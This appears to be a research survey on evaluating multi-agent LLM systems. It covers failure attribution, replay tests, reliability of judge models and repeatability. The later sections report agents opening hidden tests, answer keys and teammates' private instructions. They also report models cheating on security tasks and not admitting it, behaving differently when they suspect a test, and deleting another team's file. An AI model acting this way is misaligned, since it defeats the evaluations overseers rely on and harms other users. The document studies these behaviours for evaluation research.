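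*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that preserves experts' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs, and explained what the agent should have done. They had no guidance about which strategy was correct, and they disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the team to start with a web search blames an early decision to write code, while another considers that decision acceptable and blames a later step.

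MP-Bench accepts several answers and ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. A developer can start with the steps that all three experts marked, then consider those that only one or two marked. In and colleagues found that language models identify many of the experts' answers when they diagnose the same run several times. The researchers conclude that the models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability.

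This explanation is probably only partly right. A benchmark that accepts several answers gives a guesser more chances to be right, so its scores should be compared with those from guessing under the same rules. Step-level accuracy on Who&When rose from 14.2% to 46.2% even with one accepted answer per run, which suggests that the early methods also had real weaknesses.

Researchers can avoid some of the disagreement by causing the failures themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 12,326 labels, built by replaying the beginning of a run and then inserting one error. The source of the failure is known, but the method leaves out the cases experts disagree about, in which several agents contributed to a failure or none made an obvious mistake.

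### A failure between two agents

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) describes a failure that is particularly hard to assign to one agent. Teams of coding agents had to write a program that calculates invoices in eight steps. With two or four agents, nine of ten runs succeeded. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed.

Every failure involved rounding. Step 7's instructions were to pass on the tax unrounded, and step 8's were to round every figure once, at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions and could reconcile them. In the teams of eight, the instructions were split between two agents, and no agent was responsible for reconciling them. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs without settling whether to round at each step or only at the end. They also exchanged more messages than the teams of four, so the cause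 wasn't a simple lack of communication.

According to Destefanis and Aste, each agent's step was correct. An evaluator who has to name one agent could choose the agent for step 7 or step 8, but either choice would be arbitrary. The more natural explanation is that whoever divided the work separated two instructions that belonged together. Agent-level and step-level accuracy can't capture this explanation, because the person who designed the team doesn't appear in the trace.

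### Does re-running the failure settle it?

Reading a trace can suggest a cause, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that it can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want evidence from counterfactual re-running, in which an evaluator restores the run to an earlier point, changes one thing, and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, the change made a difference, provided that the agents wouldn't have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

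Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around this test, using 62 failed runs of single agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A model reads the failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. In another five continuations, the agent starts from the same point with its original action, which serves as a placebo:

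causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo matters because agents often recovered without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

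One failed run shows what such a test can settle. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation at step 43.

| Change | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

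Re-running gives good reason to reject the changed refund, which seems to have made matters worse. But it supports both of the other changes, so it doesn't identify one responsible step. Likewise, in the example of the invented loan period, a re-run would probably succeed with a better action by either the coder or the reviewer. Choosing between them still requires a rule about responsibility.

Agreement with other diagnoses is also a poor guide to whether a repair works. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often. This was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth in causal repair. A repair's success depends on the replacement action as well as the step where it is made, and step-level accuracy measures only the choice of step.

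Re-running has practical limits too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) could replay only 70 of 94 programming runs exactly, because some commands print random or changing values. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored copy can behave differently even when every recorded value matches the original. They saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences.

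Many failures may have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, and in 0% to 87.4% on other benchmarks. For failures in which several steps interact, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes repeating steps many times, measuring how the results shift, and dividing the credit among the steps. So far, the paper has validated this method only on synthetic cases with known answers.

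For the invoices, an evaluator could replace one message with a clear instruction to round only at the end. If the runs then succeeded, the test would show where a clearer message could have helped, but not that the original sender had done anything wrong. A better test would give steps 7 and 8 to one agent and leave the other six agents as they were. The successful teams of four come close to this test, but they also had fewer boundaries between agents elsewhere in the work. If this team of seven succeeded, the developer would know to change the division of work, even though the test hadn't identified an agent or step at fault.

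## Can the labels behind the scores be trusted?

Repair rates, failure attribution and most other process metrics depend on someone reading the trace and labeling what happened. People are too slow to do much of this. Experts needed 84 hours to label the 184 runs in Who&When, and at that pace the 2,669 traces in Luo and colleagues' study of self-checks would take about 1,200 hours. Judge models are far cheaper. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to draw up a list of failure types and label 3,211 failed debates between agents, at an estimated cost of $13 to $24. But judge models are fallible, like the systems they evaluate, and their mistakes end up in the score.

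### Three judges and twenty traces

Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 as judges. Each judge recorded whether the agent produced a complete candidate, which tool call completed it, whether the agent then checked it, and what the check found. Luo and colleagues accepted a label when at least two judges agreed. They used DeepSeek's labels in the 4% of traces where some part of the labels had no majority.

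To test the judges, the team reviewed and corrected the labels of 20 traces by hand. Against the corrected labels, DeepSeek was 86.7% accurate, Kimi 83.3% and GLM 76.7%. These percentages match 52, 50 and 46 out of 60, but no whole number out of 20, which suggests that the team counted three labels per trace: whether there was a candidate, whether the agent checked it, and what the check found. The first two are easy to label, since almost every agent produces a candidate and checks it. If all eight of DeepSeek's errors were on the third label, its accuracy on that label would be only 60%.

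Sixty labels are also too few to rank the judges. DeepSeek's true accuracy could plausibly be between 76% and 93%, and GLM's between 65% and 86%. A majority vote should do better than a single judge, but Luo and colleagues don't report how accurate the vote was.

None of these figures covers the label for when the candidate was complete, where a mistake could do the most damage. If the judges place that point too early, the software grades a half-finished program and records a wrong candidate. If they place it too late, the candidate may already include a repair, and the record omits an error that the agent found and fixed on its own. For this label, Luo and colleagues report only how often the judges agreed. All three agreed exactly in 74.3% of traces, compared with 85.2% for the labels about checking.

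GLM-5.2 was also one of the ten agents under test, so it judged its own traces. Its vote mattered only when the other two judges disagreed, which limited the effect of any favoritism.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

When the three judges give different answers about where the candidate begins, at least one of them is wrong. They differed in 25.7% of traces, so their error rates must average at least 8.6%. The true average could be much higher, because all three can make the same mistake. For example, if every judge treats a program as complete once the file exists, even when one function is still empty, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Judge models do share many errors, which is why the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

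Agreement with people is stronger evidence because a person is less likely to have the same blind spots as a model, and can open the files and run the program. But the people have to label independently. Someone correcting a judge's labels may let doubtful ones stand. If Luo and colleagues' reviewers worked this way, the accuracies for the 20 traces may be somewhat too high.

Human labels are also more useful on some cases than on others. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two judges with human experts only on tasks where the judges disagreed, since the other tasks can't show which judge is closer to human opinion. This is an efficient way to choose a judge, but it can't measure the judge's overall error rate, because cases where judges disagree are probably harder than average.

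### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct for it. Suppose the librarian's team runs 1,000 times, and a judge model reports that the agents lost a requirement in 300 runs, or 30%. The judge catches 85% of real losses (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the other runs (its specificity). The observed rate combines real losses with false alarms:

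observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%. As a check, the judge would catch 227 of 267 real losses and raise 73 false alarms among the other 733 runs, which adds up to 300. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

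The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but the evaluator has to estimate them from runs that people have labeled. Let *q* be the observed rate, *t* the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. If the judge labels *n* runs, and people separately label *n*₁ runs with a loss and *n*₀ without one, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

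For the librarian's 1,000 runs, this gives the following 95% intervals.

| Human-labeled runs used to test the judge | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 with a loss, 20 without | 12% to 41% |
| 100 with a loss, 100 without | 19% to 34% |
| 1,000 with a loss, 1,000 without | 22% to 31% |
| Judge's accuracy known exactly | 23% to 30% |

With 100 human labels of each kind, the estimate would still be uncertain by about six points in either direction, even if the judge labeled a million runs. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate, because most runs contain no loss. Extra human labels would therefore help more on runs without a loss. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags runs with and without a loss at the same rate, and no correction can recover the true rate of loss.

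The formula also gives a rough idea of how far off Luo and colleagues' error detection rate of 61.4% might be. If the judges' vote missed 10% of the real flags and reported a flag in 5% of the cases without one, the true detection rate would be about 66%. The rate of invented flags for right candidates can't be much higher than 5%, because the judges reported flags for fewer than 10% of those candidates. It could be higher for wrong candidates.

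### When the errors depend on the system

A single correction works for two systems only if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose two teams each lose a requirement in 26.7% of runs. The judge catches 85% of team A's losses but only 70% of team B's, because B's agents write long, confident summaries. For both teams, it also wrongly reports a loss in about 10% of the runs that had none. The observed rates are therefore 30% for A and 26% for B. If the evaluator corrects both rates using the sensitivity measured on A, B's "corrected" rate is 21%, and the false gap between the teams grows from four points to more than five. The evaluator needs human-labeled runs from each team to measure the judge's accuracy on each.

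*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind. It tested 12 multi-agent systems, including one that plans a task, carries out the steps and then revises the plan. In some of that system's runs, one agent found the right answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge model that reads the messages without a record of how the run ended may see the right answer and pass the run. This mistake raises the scores of systems that tend to get stuck in such loops, but not of systems that always stop.

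Some models may also be better than others at producing work that judges like. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, though he doesn't measure it.

### Broad labels and fine ones

Ma and colleagues also gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but differed on the type of failure. In one run, the final response was an apology that the system's tools couldn't determine a politician's country. GPT-OSS-120B labeled this an empty answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled it a wrong fact.

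This choice affects one of the paper's main results, that about 75% of failures are silent, meaning the system returns what looks like a usable answer. Judging by the percentages, Ma and colleagues count wrong facts as silent failures but not empty answers. Empty answers make up 16% of all failures, so a judge that put them in a category that counts as silent could raise the silent share to as much as 91%.

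Pitre and colleagues' study of debates gives a more favorable picture. Three people labeled each of 200 failed debates using six broad categories, such as poor group decisions, and a longer list of specific errors. The overlap between annotators (the labels both chose divided by the labels either chose) was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the specific errors. The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels, which makes the models look more consistent than people. But the second pair of scores uses a different scale, F1, which is related to overlap by

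F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

The annotators' agreement with each other is about 0.90 and 0.84 on this scale. The automatic labels therefore matched the human ones about as well as the annotators matched each other. But an F1 of 0.84 means about one label in six has no match.

These results come from a staged procedure in which a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarized each trace, proposed tags with supporting evidence, and then assigned the tags to categories. When Pitre and colleagues instead asked models to label whole traces directly, the results varied widely between models and were especially poor for specific errors. Many of these labels require the judge to decide whether a later message repaired an earlier mistake.

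The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. The judge labeled failed debates using a prompt worded on the assumption that something had gone wrong. For a comparison set of 500 successful debates, it was asked to identify any errors without being told the outcome. The judge found premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking the answer, in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but it found communication errors in 18% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute the higher rate of communication errors in successful debates mostly to the difference in prompts, and say they interpret only large gaps.

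Even the large gaps may be unreliable. In another experiment, a different model labeled 304 debates, half successful and half failed on the same questions, without knowing their outcomes. This time, premature consensus was about equally common in both halves. The definition and the selection of debates also changed, so the prompts may not explain the whole 51-point gap. Still, nobody can tell how much of the gap is real unless the same judge labels both groups with the same instructions.

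The team had the model label premature consensus twice, with nearly identical definitions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of debates. Since about 44% of debates had the label, two random labelings at that rate would agree on 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, is 0.62, so the two sets of labels achieved about three-fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance.

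### Judging whether an idea is good

An evaluator may want to know whether the planner chose a sensible approach, which is harder to judge than whether a message got through. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a similarly difficult question, which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, they agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgment, other researchers agreed with it 68% of the time. The final benchmark also requires a score gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. It has 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

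The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% of the time at a low one. No other model was clearly better than chance. A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger test. After a swap, ten judge models gave the same verdict on the overall quality of research proposals 70.6% to 92.5% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time. The models in Baig and colleagues' test also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question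 raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

The human labels may be part of the problem. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have led to better research. *TasteVal* (2026) uses experimental results as its ground truth, and the best model tested outperformed human experts. The tasks differ, so the two results are compatible. A low score for predicting experts' opinions doesn't necessarily mean that a model has poor judgment.

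### Getting better labels

An evaluator doesn't need a judge model for questions that software can settle. Luo and colleagues use the benchmark's official grader, rather than their judges, to decide whether a candidate is right. A log entry showing that the run timed out would have prevented the error that Ma and colleagues describe. But simple rules miss errors too, since a program can print the wrong fine without giving an error message.

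The remaining questions are easier to judge when they are worded narrowly. "Did the reviewer receive the rule about children?" is easier to answer from a trace than "Did the agents communicate well?" An evaluator can also ask the judge for evidence. In their experiment with 304 debates, Pitre and colleagues required the judge to provide word-for-word quotations, checked them against the transcript, and allowed the answer "uncertain". Checking quotations catches invented evidence, but not a misreading of a real message.

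Leaving out close calls also raises agreement. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a judge model with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, who chose the more helpful of two responses. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. In the comparisons that neither side called a tie, the judge and the speaker chose the same response 88% to 93% of the time. These percentages are little help in judging agreement on close calls, which are common when two agents are almost equally good.

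Evaluators can also combine a small number of human labels with many machine labels. People label a random sample of the runs, and the evaluator uses it to measure how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the librarian's 1,000 runs and find 55 losses, while the judge labels 62 of the same 200 as losses. The judge's rate is 3.5 points too high on those runs, so subtracting 3.5 points from its 30% rate on all 1,000 gives an estimate of 26.5%. If the judge has the sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 6 for the 200 human labels alone. Adding the 1,000 machine labels therefore reduces the margin of error only about as much as adding 100 human labels would. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, it would reduce the margin about as much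 as adding 300.

This method corrects the judge's average error even when the judge is poor, but only if the sample is random. Baig and colleagues' 92 pairs wouldn't work as a sample of all proposals, because the pairs exclude the cases that researchers found hard. Comparing two teams requires a random sample from each. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If experts disagree about which step caused a failure, as they often did in MP-Bench, the estimate will depend on which experts did the labeling.

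## Do the results repeat, and do they survive agents that exploit the test?

Even perfect labels describe only the runs an evaluator collected. If a team of agents behaves differently from one week to the next, an earlier score is a poor guide to its later behavior. Destefanis and Aste, whose eight-agent teams failed over invoice rounding, collected part of their data twice to see how much results change.

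One study used fixed test suites to grade 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, and represented each run as a network of agents and files. A message links one agent to another, and reading or writing a file links an agent to that file. Software builds the network from the log of tool calls, so the counts don't depend on a judge model. However, they leave out file operations that agents carry out through shell commands.

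The teams worked on two main tasks. In the distributed task, the experimenters split the specification of one function into four parts and gave them to the agents without telling them who had which part. In the chained task, the program had four steps. Each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps and knew only which step came just before its own. Teams had up to eight agents, or sixteen on a longer chain, and all used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

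In one collection, messages on the distributed task rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On the sixteen-step chain, the number of messages per run was almost the same with eight agents (47.0) as with sixteen (46.8), as agents switched to addressing the whole team at once. Requiring eight-agent teams to coordinate through shared files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% on the distributed task but added about 10% on the chained task, where agents already passed their work through files. Naming one agent as coordinator didn't make it a hub for messages.

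### The same teams, measured twice

Destefanis and Aste ran every configuration without a coordinator in two separate collections, with identical prompts, the same model version and ten runs each time. This gave 27 pairs of averages for each task. With so many pairs, a few will differ by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

| | Chained task | Distributed task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different message counts after correction | 0 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
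| Growth exponent in the two collections | 1.92 and 1.93 | 1.76 and 2.44 |

An exponent of 1 means that doubling the team doubles the messages, and an exponent of 2 means that it quadruples them. In one distributed configuration, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

Destefanis and Aste attribute the contrast to how much freedom each task leaves. An agent in a chain has to agree on a format with its neighbors, and there are few sensible ways to do that. On the distributed task, a team can exchange dozens of messages, or one agent can write what it knows into a file that everyone else reads. If an agent creates that file early, its teammates have less reason to send messages, so small early differences can grow large over the run.

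Freedom explains why single runs vary, but it doesn't fully explain why averages of ten runs changed so much. If both collections sampled the same behavior, a wide spread between runs would make two averages harder to tell apart, and few if any pairs would differ after correction. Thirteen pairs did differ, which suggests that something changed between the collections. Elapsed time is an unlikely cause, because the chained pairs were further apart in time and still agreed. The provider could have changed something on its servers without changing the model's name, but nobody has shown that such a change was responsible. Pan and colleagues want evaluators to retest whenever a model, prompt or tool changes, but here the results changed even though the evaluators had changed nothing.

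Success rates seem to have changed less. In six of the distributed pairs, where two agents held contradictory rules, the collections differed by at most two successes in ten, though ten runs can reveal only large differences.

### How many runs are enough?

For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±31 percentage points for ten runs, ±10 for a hundred and ±5 for four hundred. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

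Destefanis and Aste nearly drew the wrong conclusion about coordinators because their samples were small. With four agents and contradictory rules, teams with a coordinator succeeded in eight of ten runs, and teams without one succeeded in five of ten. After the second collection of runs was added, the teams without a coordinator had succeeded in 12 of 20, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 80 runs of each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

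More runs help less when results also shift between collections. If an evaluator collects *n* runs in each of *s* sessions, then

variance of the average = session variance/*s* + run variance/(*s* × *n*)

Suppose a team's average message count has a standard deviation of 10 between sessions, and the count for single runs within a session has a standard deviation of 12.

| Plan | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
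|---|---|---|
| One session of 10 runs | 10 | 10.7 |
| One session of 100 runs | 100 | 10.1 |
| Ten sessions of one run each | 10 | 4.9 |
| Ten sessions of 10 runs each | 100 | 3.4 |

Ten runs spread over ten sessions give a better estimate than a hundred runs from one session. Most evaluators collect all their runs in one session, so their margins of error leave out the variation between sessions.

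Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, recommend far fewer runs. They gave single agents four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, varying the model, the time limit, the instructions and so on, and ran each configuration five times per task. In 42% of cases the agent finished on some runs but not on others. Among serious attempts on three of the tasks, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and rerunning the same configuration produced the other 53.9%. If a single run has a share *r* of useful variance, the average of *k* runs has a share of

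*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which is 81% for five runs. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to tell configurations apart on average. But their configurations ranged from an agent with no guidance to one with a full recipe for the task. Two versions of the same good agent differ much less, so telling them apart takes many more runs.

### Dividing the variation among its sources

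An evaluator needs to know where variation comes from to decide what to repeat. Giving the same trace to the same judge several times isolates the judge's inconsistency. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this by running a judge three times on 100 traces. Running the same agent again on the same task adds the agent's variation. Changing the task, and then the system, adds the variation between tasks and between systems.

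The judge can account for a large share of the variation in results. The kappa of 0.62 between Pitre and colleagues' two labelings of premature consensus implies that about 38% of the variance in the labels came from relabeling, including the slight change in the definition. An evaluator who reran the agents but not the judge would attribute all of this variation to the agents.

Benchmark tasks are often not fully independent of one another. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration, generates many test cases from each template. Subcategory and template together explained a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores. An evaluator therefore learns less from ten cases from one template than from ten cases from different templates.

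Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. They ask whether a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses. Their coefficient runs from 0 to 1:

ranking coefficient = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks, *H* is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and *E* is all remaining variance. The evaluator uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. If *M* = 1, *T* = 2, *H* = 1 and *E* = 3.3, the coefficient is 0.64 with 50 tasks and two harnesses. Increasing the number of tasks to 5,000 raises it only to 0.67, but using six harnesses with 50 tasks raises it to 0.82.

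The real leaderboards show a similar pattern. For models, the coefficient ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across nine benchmarks, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10. For fixed combinations of model and harness, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. A company can therefore rely on a combination's rank much more if it will use that combination than if it will put the same model into its own harness. For ranking models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

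These estimates are rough. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so agreement between harnesses on one benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. The leaderboards also rarely repeated a run, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate run-to-run variation from the rest of *E*. Because they had no repeated sessions either, if a system happened to do well throughout the week of its test, that luck would count as a real advantage. The figures above 0.9 may therefore be too high.

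### Agents that look for the answers

Repeating a measurement doesn't help if agents get their high scores by exploiting the test. In Destefanis and Aste's main experiment, the hidden tests and a reference solution were in folders next to the agents' own. The prompts contained no instruction to look for these files and no rule against it. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. In 129 runs, an agent opened a teammate's private instructions.

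Destefanis and Aste then repeated the most important eight-agent configurations of the distributed task in another 244 runs. They moved the real files away and left decoys with the same names, each containing only a placeholder. In 80% of these runs, at least one agent opened the decoy test file, and in 66%, at least one opened the decoy of a teammate's instructions.

The 80% applies to teams. If all eight agents were equally likely to open the decoy, independently of one another, each would have done so about 18% of the time. Opening the file also doesn't establish that an agent intended to cheat. An agent that lacks part of the specification has an ordinary reason to look around, and the agents openly reported what they found. Destefanis and Aste call the behavior a search for the answer key, but their logs don't show why the agents opened the file.

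Access to the tests can raise the success rate. In most of the repeated configurations, two agents held contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items is valid, and the tests enforced only one of those rules. An agent could find out which one by reading the tests. The published counts for these configurations add up to 79 successes in 90 runs (88%) when teams could reach the real tests, and 138 in 184 (75%) when they could reach only decoys. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large, but the runs come from different collections, so the gap may partly reflect the same unexplained shifts as the message counts.

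Agents that exploit the test also distort process metrics. In one configuration, the network recorded 38.8 file reads per run, but only about 15 were of the team's own files. Most of the others were agents opening the tests, the solution or files from other runs, so the total overstates how much the agents worked together. Metrics of self-checking would also be misleading for a coder that copies the reference solution. Its first candidate would be right and would pass its check, so the run would raise the agent's pass reliability even though the agent had verified nothing.

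Two findings held up when agents could not open the real files. Naming a coordinator again made no difference to success, and requiring shared files again replaced most messages, which fell from 134 per run to 26 with contradictory rules and from 119 to 21 without them. A third finding did not repeat. In the main experiment, teams that could not use shared files succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without a coordinator but only 6 of 10 with one. In the repeat, the figures were 20 of 30 and 21 of 32. Destefanis and Aste attribute the original difference to the exposed files, though chance could also explain it. The repeat did not test how the number of messages grows with team size. To check the main experiment's confirmatory results, Destefanis and Aste instead excluded every run in which an agent had opened outside files, and the results held.

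### How much cheating is there?

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 computer security tasks and inspected every trace for cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%. The models' true ability probably lies between the two figures, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

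When the instructions forbade cheating most strictly, its rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts, but these increases could be due to chance because the 1,518 traces include only one run per model, task and prompt.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat on some of the institute's security tests. Cheating showed no clear trend with capability. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Evaluators therefore have to examine what agents did as well as what they wrote, and even then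 they will miss some cases. AISI treats the cheating rates from its own monitor as lower limits.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, at the other end of the range. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

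Differences among the models that cheat least may be due to chance. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. When an evaluator compares models from opposite ends of this range on a test they can exploit, the one that cheats more may well score higher without being more capable.

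Some models also write during a test that they think they are being tested. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is with real users. An evaluator can compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but an agent can suspect a test without writing so, just as AISI's models often cheated without discussing it. The two groups of runs may also differ for other reasons. For example, a task that looks artificial may be easier as well as more likely to make the agent suspect a test. Comparing runs of the same task that differ only in the signs of a test would give better evidence.

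### When a metric becomes a training target

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more frequent. A developer who wants more careful agents might reward them for checking their work. Suppose the librarian's coder earns 1 point for a correct program and 0.1 for each check. If it succeeds 60% of the time and runs two checks per program, it averages 0.8 points per program. Confirming eight more times that the output file exists would double that reward without improving the programs. Raising its success rate to 80% would add only 0.2 points.

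That argument rests on incentives, not on results from an agent trained this way. But there is evidence that asking agents to check more doesn't necessarily make them check better. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt demanded that agents verify their answers. The share of runs with a check against reference data rose only from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest one, and in about three quarters of runs the agents checked only the format. When the agents could instead call a tool that scored their answer against the correct one, the share of such checks roughly tripled and scores rose. The agents received instructions rather than rewards, so the experiment shows which checks they readily make, but not what they would learn from rewards.

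Some process metrics have already been used as training targets, with mixed results. Hathidara's agent, trained to predict its own failures in ALFWorld, learned mostly that it usually fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge solutions, and those models also became better at solving problems. The models were rewarded for correct verdicts, which are harder to fake than a large number of checks.

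Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behavior. The East Money report mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. That research concerns cheating in general, and it is not known whether rewarding an agent for the number of checks it runs would have the same effect. A milder problem would be an agent that learns to run more checks without getting better at finding errors. A developer could test for this by rewarding checks in training and separately measuring the error detection rate on a fixed set of faulty programs that the agent has never seen, to see whether the number of checks rises while the detection rate doesn't.

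## How could a metric be shown to measure what it claims?

Measuring the error detection rate on a fixed set of faulty programs would show whether a rewarded agent had become better at finding errors, but only if the rate is a valid measure of that skill. Nobody can observe the skill directly. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests, so they support a test's validity with several kinds of indirect evidence. An evaluator could do the same for agents.

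| Kind of evidence | What an evaluator would ask about the error detection rate |
|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | Do the errors in the test include forgotten requirements as well as crashes? |
| Agreement (convergent validity) | Do checkers with high rates also do well on other tests of finding errors? |
| Separation (discriminant validity) | Does the rate differ from measures of other skills, such as writing programs? |
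| Response to planted faults | Does the rate fall when someone inserts errors that are harder to see? |
| Prediction (predictive validity) | Do checkers with high rates catch more errors in later work? |
| Response to intervention | Does the rate rise when someone improves the checker, and do results improve too? |

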